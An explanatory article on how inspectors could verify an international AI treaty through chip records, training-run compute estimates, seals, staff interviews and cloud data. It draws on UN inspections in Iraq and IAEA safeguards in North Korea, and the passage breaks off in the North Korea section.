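# Inspection powers for an international AI treaty: records, sealed hardware, staff interviews and cloud telemetry

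## What an AI inspectorate would check

An AI inspectorate would be an international body, or one run jointly by several states, that checks whether governments and companies comply with a treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, no such body or treaty exists. The idea comes from arms control, where inspectors have counted missiles, measured uranium stocks and taken samples in chemical plants for decades. In that field, verification means methods that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules.

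Proposals for an AI treaty usually put their main limits on training, the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters. These are the numbers, often many billions of them, that largely make up the model and together determine how it responds to an input. During training, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats this a great many times. A large training run ties up expensive equipment in a known place for weeks or months. An inspector who arrives after it ends has much less to look at, because the finished model is a file that fits on a few disks and runs on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

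### What a training run leaves behind

A large run needs AI chips, which are processors specialised for AI. Their computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Because these chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and only a handful of companies can make them, buying several thousand produces many records, including orders, invoices, customs forms, serial numbers and delivery notes. The seller and the shipper keep their own copies, which a buyer that falsifies its books cannot alter.

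The chips are housed in a data center, a building with a heavy power connection, cooling equipment and fast network links between the machines. The electricity company meters the power. Chips working on the same training run proceed in lockstep and exchange results after every step, so network traffic and power draw tend to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. The workload of chips that answer users' questions follows demand, which is usually higher by day than by night. Measurements of power and network traffic are called telemetry when equipment or its operator sends them out automatically. They can suggest what sort of work a cluster is doing, but an operator who knows what inspectors look for could try to imitate the pattern of permitted work.

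Software keeps more detailed records. A scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, logs who started each job, when, on how many chips and for how long. The training code logs the model's error at each step and saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at a given moment, so that engineers can restart a long run after the hardware fails, as it often does. Checkpoints may be the best technical evidence. With two successive checkpoints and the code and data used between them, an inspector can repeat that stretch of training and see whether it ends, within small numerical differences, where the operator claims it did. However, the operator writes all these files and can delete or rewrite them.

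The training data leave traces in storage systems, download records and licensing contracts. A large training run also involves researchers, engineers and technicians, who remember what they worked on and wrote messages to one another about it. Their employer cannot change what they remember, though it can coach or frighten them.

Many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, which gives inspectors another source of evidence. The provider knows how many chips a customer used and when, because it bills for them, and it can usually observe power draw and network traffic. It does not necessarily know what the customer was computing, and it may not know who the chips were for if one company rents on behalf of another.

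### Counting the computation

Treaty drafters need a measure of how large a run is, and the common one is the number of arithmetic steps it takes. These steps are floating-point operations, or FLOP. The total follows from four quantities:

FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

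The MIRI draft, a model treaty that the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, published in November 2025, includes a small worked example. Take 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. In FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits, one H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. At 50 percent utilisation the 16 chips together manage

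16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second.

Dividing 10^22 by this rate gives about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about two years. The draft uses both amounts as thresholds. The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters, which reach the thresholds sooner. Its last column counts only the chips' own maximum power draw, at 700 watts each.

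| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Power of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years | 11 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | 0.7 megawatts |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 70 megawatts |

A site that draws 70 megawatts is hard to hide from a satellite or an electricity company, but one that draws 11 kilowatts uses only about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. The lower a treaty sets its limit, the less its inspectors can rely on power use and buildings to find sites, and the more they depend on records of who bought the chips.

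An operator can misstate any term in the formula. Suppose a company declares 1,000 H100s running for 20 days in FP8 at 25 percent utilisation. That comes to about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the limit of 10^24. If the true utilisation was 50 percent, the run used 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP and broke the limit, even though the declared chip count and dates were correct. An H100 works about half as fast with 16-bit numbers as in FP8, so an inspector who knows the chips and the hours but not the number format can be wrong by a factor of two.

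Inspectors can also estimate the total computation from the model instead of the hardware. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or fragment of a word in the training data). A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^24 FLOP. An inspector with access to a checkpoint and the data records can compare this figure with the estimate from chips and time. If the hardware could have done three times as much work as the model required, the operator would need to explain the difference. It may be due to failed attempts or idle machines, or to the training of a second model.

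If inspectors count each training run separately, a developer can evade a limit by stopping just below it, saving a checkpoint and continuing from it later at another site. Each part would look like a separate, permitted run. Inspectors therefore have to trace the parameters from one run to the next and count the connected runs together.

### Three questions and six powers

A treaty would normally start from a declaration, a state's formal statement of the sites, chips or activities that the treaty covers. Inspectors would first check whether the declaration is true. If a state reports 5,000 chips at a site, inspectors can count them, read their serial numbers and compare these with the seller's records. This is close to an ordinary audit and requires little more than access to the building and the records.

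It is harder for inspectors to establish whether the declared chips do only what the state says they do, because a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A visit covers only one day, so inspectors need power and network meters or protected logs to cover the time between visits. For chips that are supposed to be switched off, they can use seals, which are devices that show whether anyone has opened, moved or started the equipment since the last visit.

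Monitoring declared sites will not reveal chips or sites that no one declared. To find those, inspectors need sales records, satellite images, tips from staff and, where the treaty allows it, short-notice visits to places the state never listed. They can compare manufacturers' records with the government's declaration. If the records show that 20,000 H100s entered a country and its government declares 18,500, then 1,500 are unaccounted for, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight days at the rate above. The shortfall does not prove a violation, since chips break and traders resell them, but inspectors can ask the government to explain it and check whether the explanation covers all 1,500 chips. Matching totals do not rule out undeclared chips, because smuggled chips may not appear in the import records at all.

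The evidence for these three tasks lies in different hands, and no single legal right reaches all of it. Six powers come into consideration:

- Inspectors could read and copy logs, purchase records and other documents held by developers, chip sellers and data centers.
- They could seal AI chips or attach monitoring equipment to them, and come back to check that both are intact.
- They could question engineers and other staff in conditions that protect them from their employer and their government.
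- They could require cloud companies to hand over data on who used how much computing capacity, and when.
- They could send expert teams drawn from several countries, so that no single government controls the findings.
- They could refer a suspected violation to a political body with the authority to act on it.

The last of these determines what happens after the others have found something or a state has refused to let inspectors in.

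### The diplomatic position in December 2026

None of the official statements on AI that governments issued in the second half of 2026 grants anyone a right of inspection. The members of the United Nations met in Geneva on July 6 and 7 for their first dedicated discussion of AI governance, according to the European Union's statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI inspection treaty, took up the subject at two summits in the autumn.

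The call that comes nearest to an inspectorate is a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission, which the Dutch government published on September 22. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The statement also proposes mandatory tests before a model's release and assessment by outside experts with sufficient access. Such tests would examine the finished model, which would not show how many chips its developer owns. The signatories' only step on verification itself was to ask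 others to consider it.

Three days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' texts side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". In both, the dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text and the bulletin in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) place it in November.

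The incident channel, which some have compared to the Cold War "red telephone", sounds more practical. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Even if incidents were well defined, the sender would decide what to report, and the receiving government would have no means of checking the warning.

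The American side quickly set limits. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Within a week of the visit, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies.

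Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump and Xi met on November 19 and discussed AI. The main result Bessent reported was an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency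 Xinhua (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the presidents' own conversation was the promised exchange. Neither mentions inspections. The understanding on military decisions would need different checks from a limit on training, because inspectors cannot tell from invoices, job logs and power readings who or what ordered a strike. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" after the meeting but acknowledged that the two had not defined them, and he declared his opposition to strong regulation the same day.

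Meanwhile the United States continued to act on its own, through national export rules that do not require China's consent. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centers abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power, AsiaOne also reports.

Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in late November UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader appeal, giving governments a year to agree on rules for AI risks that would include every country. He also warned that human control over the technology requires international oversight, according to the article. His appeal does not bind governments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global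 AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, although Stanciuc notes that Britain stayed out of the September statement.

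## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: seized documents and private interviews

International inspectors have never held wider powers than they did in Iraq. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq from Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the chemical, biological and missile disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, checked the nuclear part. UNSCOM worked in Iraq until December 1998. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), worked there for less than four months, from late November 2002 to March 2003.

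Iraq was defeated and under sanctions, so it was in no position to bargain over its inspectors' rights. UNMOVIC's own *Observations and Lessons Learned* considers it unlikely that later inspectorates would receive a similar right to go anywhere at any time. The United States and China would negotiate an AI treaty as equals, so Iraq serves mainly as an upper bound. It suggests how much inspectors can learn, and what they still miss, when they have nearly every legal power they ask for.

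### What the resolutions granted

In April 1991 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) gave Iraq 15 days to declare its weapons and their locations. Inspectors could visit the declared sites and any others that UNSCOM designated. An exchange of letters in May set out the inspectors' practical rights. According to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), these included visits without notice, interviews, samples, aerial photographs and the right to examine and copy records.

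Iraq's first declarations left out a great deal, and in June 1991 its officials kept an IAEA team away from sites it wanted to see, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). The Council responded in August with *Resolution 707* (1991), which spelled out the inspectors' right of access. Iraq did not accept the resolution until the following year. In December 1999 a divided Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC through *Resolution 1284* (1999). Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999) records 11 votes in favour, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. Iraq kept the new inspectors out for almost three years. It let them in after the Council voted 15 to 0 in November 2002 for a final, much stronger resolution, which the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002) reprints in full.

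| Resolution | Places | Records | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 687 (April 1991) | "urgent, on-site inspection" of declared sites and "any additional locations" | No separate right | No separate right |
| 707 (August 1991) | "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to any and all areas" | The same access to "records" | Iraq must answer inspectors' questions fully and promptly |
| 1284 (December 1999) | As in 707 | As in 707 | Access to "all officials and other persons under the authority of the Iraqi Government" |
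| 1441 (November 2002) | Adds underground and presidential sites, and a right to stop traffic around a site | Adds the right to "seize and export" documents | "private access to all officials and other persons", inside or outside Iraq |

Resolution 1441 also entitled inspectors to the names of everyone who had worked on the weapons programmes and forbade Iraq to search the inspectors' baggage. The heads of UNMOVIC and the IAEA had to report any interference directly to the Security Council at once, whereas elsewhere the IAEA goes through its own governing board first.

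### Four days in a parking lot

The best-known use of these powers came in September 1991. A 44-person IAEA team led by David Kay found a large store of papers in Baghdad about Iraq's efforts to build nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials took back some of the papers. When the inspectors refused to hand over a second set, Iraq would not let them leave with it, and the team spent four days in the parking lot outside, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

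Kay gave interviews to American television during the siege, and Iraq and the United States moved closer to armed confrontation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dogged Nuclear Inspectors in Global Spotlight* (1991). The soldiers withdrew shortly before 1 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors* describes inspectors asleep in cars and buses who still had their files, videotapes and film. They waited until dawn to move, partly to avoid carrying the documents through the city in the dark.

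The inspectors' legal right to keep the documents was less clear than the outcome suggests. The letters of May 1991, as UNMOVIC summarised them, let inspectors copy and photograph records. The explicit right to take originals out of the country, without a search, came only in 2002. In 1991 the team kept the papers because it refused to give them up, the dispute had drawn international attention and Iraq had reason to fear another war. An AI inspectorate whose treaty grants only "access to records" could face the same dispute at a data center, probably with less leverage.

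Iraqi records and site visits together showed that Iraq's nuclear programme had imported carbon-fibre rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and maraging steel, which is useful in both centrifuges and bombs. American officials hoped that the newly found files would contain a master list of foreign suppliers, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA at the time and later UNMOVIC, wrote in a memoir quoted by the British Iraq Inquiry that the documents supplied crucial and convincing evidence. He also wrote that the discovery of secret uranium enrichment led to agreement on the need for stricter IAEA inspections.

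This success was hard to repeat. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had removed almost all the relevant documents from its declared sites before inspections began. For four years inspectors had to rely mostly on fragments of information. In 1992 an UNSCOM team visiting a state construction company saw a diagram on the director's wall showing all the company's completed projects, including nuclear, chemical, biological and missile facilities. A telephone directory of the state body in charge of military industry, found in 1995, helped inspectors work out who reported to whom.

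In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who ran the military industries, defected to Jordan. His defection prompted Iraq to lead inspectors to the main archive, a large collection of programme documents that it claimed he had hidden at a chicken farm. *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2004) reports that some papers inspectors obtained in 1995 may record an offer by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan to sell Iraq a nuclear weapon design.

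Inspectors also received forgeries, drafts and private notes, and had to judge how far to trust each one. UNMOVIC concluded that documents alone were unlikely to expose a hidden programme, because no inspection is fast enough to stop people from destroying or moving them. Copies held by suppliers and banks abroad were safer from the Iraqi government, but inspectors could not always obtain them.

### Supplier and import records

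Iraq bought most of what it needed for its chemical, biological and missile programmes. Between the mid-1970s and 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers provided critical equipment and materials, and about 80 branches of foreign banks handled the payments. When export controls tightened in the 1980s, Iraq used brokers, false end-user certificates, shipments through third countries and sometimes cash. Each intermediary made a purchase harder to trace, but most also created more records outside Iraq. UNMOVIC considered procurement data one of its main tools for checking Iraq's declarations.

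Inspectors began tracing Iraq's imports with sales records from the governments of supplier countries and with the labels, serial numbers and shipping marks on crates in Iraq. They then visited banks and customs offices and questioned everyone from senior managers to the truck drivers who had delivered the goods. One former supplier gave them the quantity and serial numbers of the missiles it had sold, so they could try to account for each one. Other suppliers' data led them to dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had not declared.

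Al Hakam, a plant in the desert, is the clearest case of records succeeding where visits had failed. In May 1991 Iraq declared it as a future factory for vaccines or single-cell protein, a kind of animal feed. When inspectors visited that September, they found air defences around the perimeter, bunker-like buildings, widely separated sections, and a business plan that made little economic sense. They suspected that Iraq had intended the site for biological weapons, but had no proof that it had made any there. The one laboratory that tested samples from the equipment reported negative results, and the plant lacked the safety features that the inspectors expected at a site handling deadly germs. Foreign governments had not named Al Hakam to the inspectors, and none of the sites they did name turned out to have belonged to the biological programme.

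The proof came from growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Packaging that inspectors found in Iraq led them to a foreign supplier, which told them the exact types and quantities it had sold. They could then draw up a material balance, which compares what a country imported with what it has used and what it has left. Iraq could not convincingly explain the difference, and in July 1995, a month before Kamel fled, it admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk at Al Hakam. After he fled, it admitted production at two more civilian sites. One was a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant that inspectors had been visiting since 1991 and had judged legitimate.

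The investigation of VX, a nerve agent, went through similar stages. In 1991 Iraq admitted only to laboratory research. By 1995 UNSCOM had evidence of much more. In 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes of VX and acquired about 650 tonnes of chemicals for making it, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005). Purchase records showed the scale, and interviews and defectors' accounts then exposed gaps in Iraq's story. Inspectors found chemical traces on the equipment only in 1997, once they knew which plant to sample.

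The method's weakness is that it depends on sellers who may themselves have broken the law. Several governments and companies refused to reveal what they had sold, and others waited until they were sure that the inspectors could keep the information confidential. In early 1999 UNSCOM was still waiting for replies it needed from governments to verify Iraq's declared purchases (UNSCOM 1999). Tracing imports as they happened worked better. From 1996 both the supplier and Iraq had to notify the UN of goods with possible weapons uses, and inspectors checked the goods at the border and again where Iraq installed them. UNMOVIC noted that Iraq welcomed the arrangement because it allowed legitimate imports to continue.

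### Interviews with and without minders

Interviews posed a different problem, because the people with the knowledge usually had the most to fear. Iraq coached interviewees in advance, sometimes failed to produce people the inspectors had asked for, and sent officials to sit in on conversations. These minders could interrupt and report every answer.

Inspectors still learned a good deal, mainly by putting the same questions to managers, engineers, technicians and guards and using contradictions between their answers to find weaknesses in the cover story. Much of the work was tedious. In April 1994, for instance, a team of seven spent five days asking senior officials to confirm what Iraq had said about its chemical weapons in talks the month before, and obtained new documents, CBW Events records.

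Some of the problems with the interviews came from the inspection side. In its review, UNMOVIC complained that inspectors asked vague questions in the hope of learning something revealing. Many recordings were inaudible, interpreters missed technical terms, and inspectors who compared notes found that they had understood the same answer differently. UNMOVIC recommended that each team decide beforehand who would ask which questions, and in what order.

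To counter the minders, Resolution 1441 gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA a right to question people that was, on paper, as strong as any inspectorate has had. They could choose the place and manner of an interview, exclude Iraqi observers, and help the interviewee travel abroad with family members.

In practice, Iraqis could still refuse to be interviewed in private. Blix told the Security Council on January 27, 2003 that UNMOVIC had invited 11 people to private interviews in Baghdad. All had said they would speak only at the offices of Iraq's monitoring directorate or with an Iraqi official present. Blix thought they might want evidence that they had said nothing their government would dislike. A witness or a tape gives interviewees some protection, because they cannot otherwise prove what they said. But it also gives the government a full account of the conversation, so the inspectors pressed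 for interviews with neither.

Three people agreed to speak on UNMOVIC's terms just before Blix visited Baghdad in February, and he found these interviews informative. By March 7 UNMOVIC had asked 38 people and ten had accepted, seven of them in the previous week. Blix still doubted that anyone in Iraq could speak free of pressure. He said he would soon ask for interviews abroad, but UNMOVIC left Iraq before holding any.

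Scientists who accepted the offer of travel could take a spouse and children to safety, but would leave parents, siblings and cousins behind. Iraqis also knew that Kamel had gone home in February 1996 after being promised a pardon, and that his own clan had killed him within days.

In 2004, a year after Saddam Hussein's government fell, Iraqi scientists told the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for the weapons after the invasion, that they had destroyed anthrax in 1991 near a presidential palace in Baghdad. Iraq had always maintained, correctly, that the anthrax was gone, but it had never declared this site and had given a false account of where it disposed of the agent. The scientists had apparently been too afraid to correct that account. AI researchers would rarely face such serious danger, though one who works for a secretive state programme might.

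### Inspectors on loan and inspectors on the payroll

UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments, which paid their salaries while the UN paid for their travel and expenses. This was cheap and quick, and the first team reached Iraq within two months of the commission's creation. In the early years, countries sent some of their best people. UNSCOM had little choice but to borrow experts in certain subjects, since only a handful of states had anyone who had produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk.

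Most of these inspectors took part in only one or two missions and then went home with what they had learned. Loyalty was a more serious problem. In 1998 the headquarters had just over 60 staff, more than 40 of them on loan, and UNMOVIC later conceded that it had sometimes been hard to show that they answered only to the commission. The commission also depended on governments for more than staff. The United States supplied a U-2 surveillance aircraft, governments provided satellite pictures, and national laboratories analysed the samples. Sometimes only one laboratory tested a sample. Iraq received no share of the samples and disputed several results.

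Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for its enemies and for a time barred American inspectors. In early 1999 American newspapers, chiefly The Washington Post, reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, partly through equipment hidden in UNSCOM's monitoring system without the commission's knowledge. UNMOVIC wrote only of a "strong perception" that UNSCOM was compromised and under American influence. The perception alone did harm, because every request to enter a ministry or a palace now looked like a possible search for bombing targets.

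UNSCOM withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes and before the reports appeared. The reports probably made its return impossible, and a UN panel recommended a fully independent successor. Iraq then went without inspectors for almost four years. UNMOVIC found that monitoring had stopped Iraq's forbidden missile work in the 1990s and that Iraq resumed it only in this period.

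UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. The differences reached into most of its procedures:

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | On loan from governments | On UN contracts, with a reserve list from more than 50 countries |
| Training | About three days for chief inspectors, mostly on the job for others | Several weeks for everyone |
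| Satellite pictures | Almost all from governments | Partly bought on the commercial market |
| Samples | National laboratories, no share for Iraq | At least two laboratories, one portion for Iraq |
| Intelligence | Exchanges with governments | One way only, from governments to UNMOVIC |

By February 2003 UNMOVIC had 75 professional staff of 30 nationalities at headquarters and more than 200 people in Iraq. UNMOVIC observed that, with such mixed teams, Iraq could no longer accuse all the inspectors of serving a hidden agenda.

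UNMOVIC's independence had drawbacks. It had two years to train people only because Iraq was refusing to admit them, and it had kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. The one-way rule on intelligence may also have discouraged governments from sharing what they knew, since UNMOVIC didn't tell them whether their tips were any good. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, objected that under the new rules the Council would spend its energy supervising UNMOVIC's chairman instead of controlling Iraq. UNMOVIC still judged direct employment the better choice. This was possible partly because the inspectors received 0.8 percent of Iraq's oil revenue under the UN sanctions programme, so they did not have to ask individual governments for aircraft and salaries.

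### Sound findings and a political decision

By 1998 the inspectors had done most of what the Council had asked. They had overseen the destruction of thousands of chemical weapons, hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent and the whole Al Hakam complex. The IAEA had removed all known weapons-usable nuclear material. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA reported in February 1999 that it saw no sign of meaningful amounts remaining, although it could not be absolutely certain, and a UN panel concluded that the bulk of the banned programmes had been eliminated. The exception was the biological programme, for which UNSCOM could not even draw up a material balance because it had no reliable figures for either side of the balance.

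UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 27, 2002 and March 18, 2003. Inspectors had not visited 88 of those sites before. UNMOVIC followed up intelligence about underground factories and mobile laboratories and found neither, but it found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began to destroy them under UNMOVIC's supervision. These findings did not fit the American government's public claims. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, a CIA assessment released in October 2002, stated as fact that Baghdad possessed chemical and biological weapons.

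After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country more freely than any UN team had. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks and given up its nuclear programme after the 1991 war. The UN inspectors had been broadly right, and Iraq's later declarations had been accurate on most points.

None of this prevented the war, partly because of how Iraq had disarmed. In 1991 it destroyed many weapons secretly, with no witnesses and few records, and afterwards it could not prove that it had done so. Iraq said it had blown up 157 biological bombs. Inspectors had accounted for 128 of them by March 2003, some after Iraq dug up the site again that February. UNMOVIC considered the remaining 29 harmless even if they were intact, because anything inside would have decayed. Similar gaps in the accounts filled most of UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*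 (2003), a 173-page working document dated March 6. A long list of missing items looked like a list of hidden weapons to a government that distrusted Iraq, and Iraq had given grounds for distrust by lying for four years in the early 1990s. UNMOVIC acknowledged that proving a negative is close to impossible for any inspected country.

The incentives for Iraq to cooperate had also stopped working. Under Resolution 687, the embargo on Iraq's exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The Council reviewed the sanctions forty times up to August 1998 and left them in place each time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. Iraqi officials began to say that the inspectors would always want more, and that the inspections were a pretext for keeping the country weak. In Resolution 1284, the Council later offered to suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time in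 return for full cooperation, but Iraq did not accept.

The decision to invade did not depend on the inspectors' findings. Resolution 1441 declared Iraq already in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a last chance to comply. It required Blix and his IAEA counterpart, Mohamed ElBaradei, to report obstruction to the Council, which would then meet to consider the situation. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that Council members had voted for this text while disagreeing about which violations might justify an attack. The resolution gave the inspectors no means of stopping a government that had already decided to attack. On March 7, 2003, ElBaradei reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and Blix told the same meeting that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The inspectors left Iraq on March 18, and the invasion began on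 March 20.

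## North Korea and Iran: accounts, seals and referral to the Security Council

Iraq had to accept inspectors, but nearly every other country has agreed to them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material, under a system called safeguards. By June 30, 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements of some kind in force with 191 states.

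North Korea and Iran both accepted such agreements. In each country, inspectors found evidence that the government had left something out of its declarations, and the IAEA reported the matter to the UN Security Council. Both governments later shut inspectors out of the most important sites.

### From declaration to complementary access

A state first declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and gives the IAEA the design of each facility. Inspectors walk through the buildings to look for pipes or rooms missing from the drawings. The operator then records every receipt, shipment and change of form of the material, and the state sends regular summaries to the IAEA in Vienna.

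About once a year the operator takes stock. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, counting items, weighing containers and sending samples to a laboratory. They then work out whether anything is missing:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks inside pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain, and at a big plant that error may be large enough to hide the material for a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state could make a bomb with roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium. If a plant handles 800 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the error is up to 8 kilograms, so that much could go missing without showing up in the measurements.

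Uranium is usable in a bomb only if a large enough share of it is the isotope uranium-235. That share is 0.7 percent in natural uranium, typically less than 5 percent in power reactor fuel, and about 90 percent in weapons. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share. The IAEA aims to check unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, because a state could turn them into a weapon quickly.

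These checks can confirm a declaration, but they reveal little about places a state has left out. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's members agreed in 1997 on a model Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. A state that accepts it also reports on activities such as mining uranium, making centrifuge parts and doing research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit further locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which the IAEA calls complementary access. The host may arrange managed access, hiding unrelated secrets as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

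### How seals and cameras work

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 sites, an average of two to three per site. Between visits the agency relies on seals and cameras, and in recent years it has kept more than 20,000 seals and well over 1,000 cameras in place worldwide. These preserve continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it, so inspectors do not have to measure everything again on each visit.

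The traditional metal seal is a cap about the size of a large coin. An inspector threads a wire through the lid or valve, pulls both ends into the cap and snaps it shut. Each cap has random marks inside, which technicians photograph before use. At the next visit the inspector cuts the wire, fits a new seal and sends the old one to Vienna, where technicians compare the marks with the photograph and look for signs of tampering. These seals are cheap, but inspectors must wait for the results from Vienna. The IAEA has begun replacing them with a model that inspectors can check on the spot.

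A fibre-optic seal uses a loop of many thin plastic fibres. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade inside it cuts some of the fibres at random. Light sent through the loop then comes out as a pattern of bright and dark dots, which the inspector photographs. Anyone who cuts and rejoins the loop will almost certainly change the pattern.

The electronic version continuously sends pulses of light through its loop and records the time of every interruption. It can send this record to Vienna, cryptographically protected against alteration, so the IAEA may learn within hours that someone has opened a container. Facility staff can also open and close the seal for routine work without an inspector present, because the log records each opening and a camera can record what they did.

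A broken seal proves only that its wire loop has opened or failed. Forklifts hit seals and wires corrode, so inspectors first measure the contents again. If everything is there, the break may have been an accident, but if material is missing, inspectors still do not know who took it or where it went. An intact seal does not prove that nothing was removed, because someone could cut through the back of the container, so inspectors also examine its walls and welds. It also cannot show whether the operator lied about the contents when the container was sealed. Seals on AI chips, which several designs propose, would have the same weaknesses.

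### North Korea's plutonium samples

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. The following month it declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. The work had taken place at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste and wiped surfaces inside the processing plant. The laboratories could date the separation because plutonium-241 decays into americium, with half of it gone after about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the more americium a particle contains relative to its remaining plutonium-241, the more time has passed since separation. The particles from Yongbyon had several different ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium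 and the waste also differed in composition, although they should have matched if both came from a single batch.

North Korea had therefore made more plutonium than it declared, but the samples did not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms. Inspectors might have been able to find out by examining the missing waste. American satellite photographs showed two places near the plant that looked like waste stores, and North Korea appeared to have disguised them with earth and trees. Inspectors had visited one building there in 1992 and seen only one storey, but photographs taken during construction showed another below it. North Korea said both places were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme.

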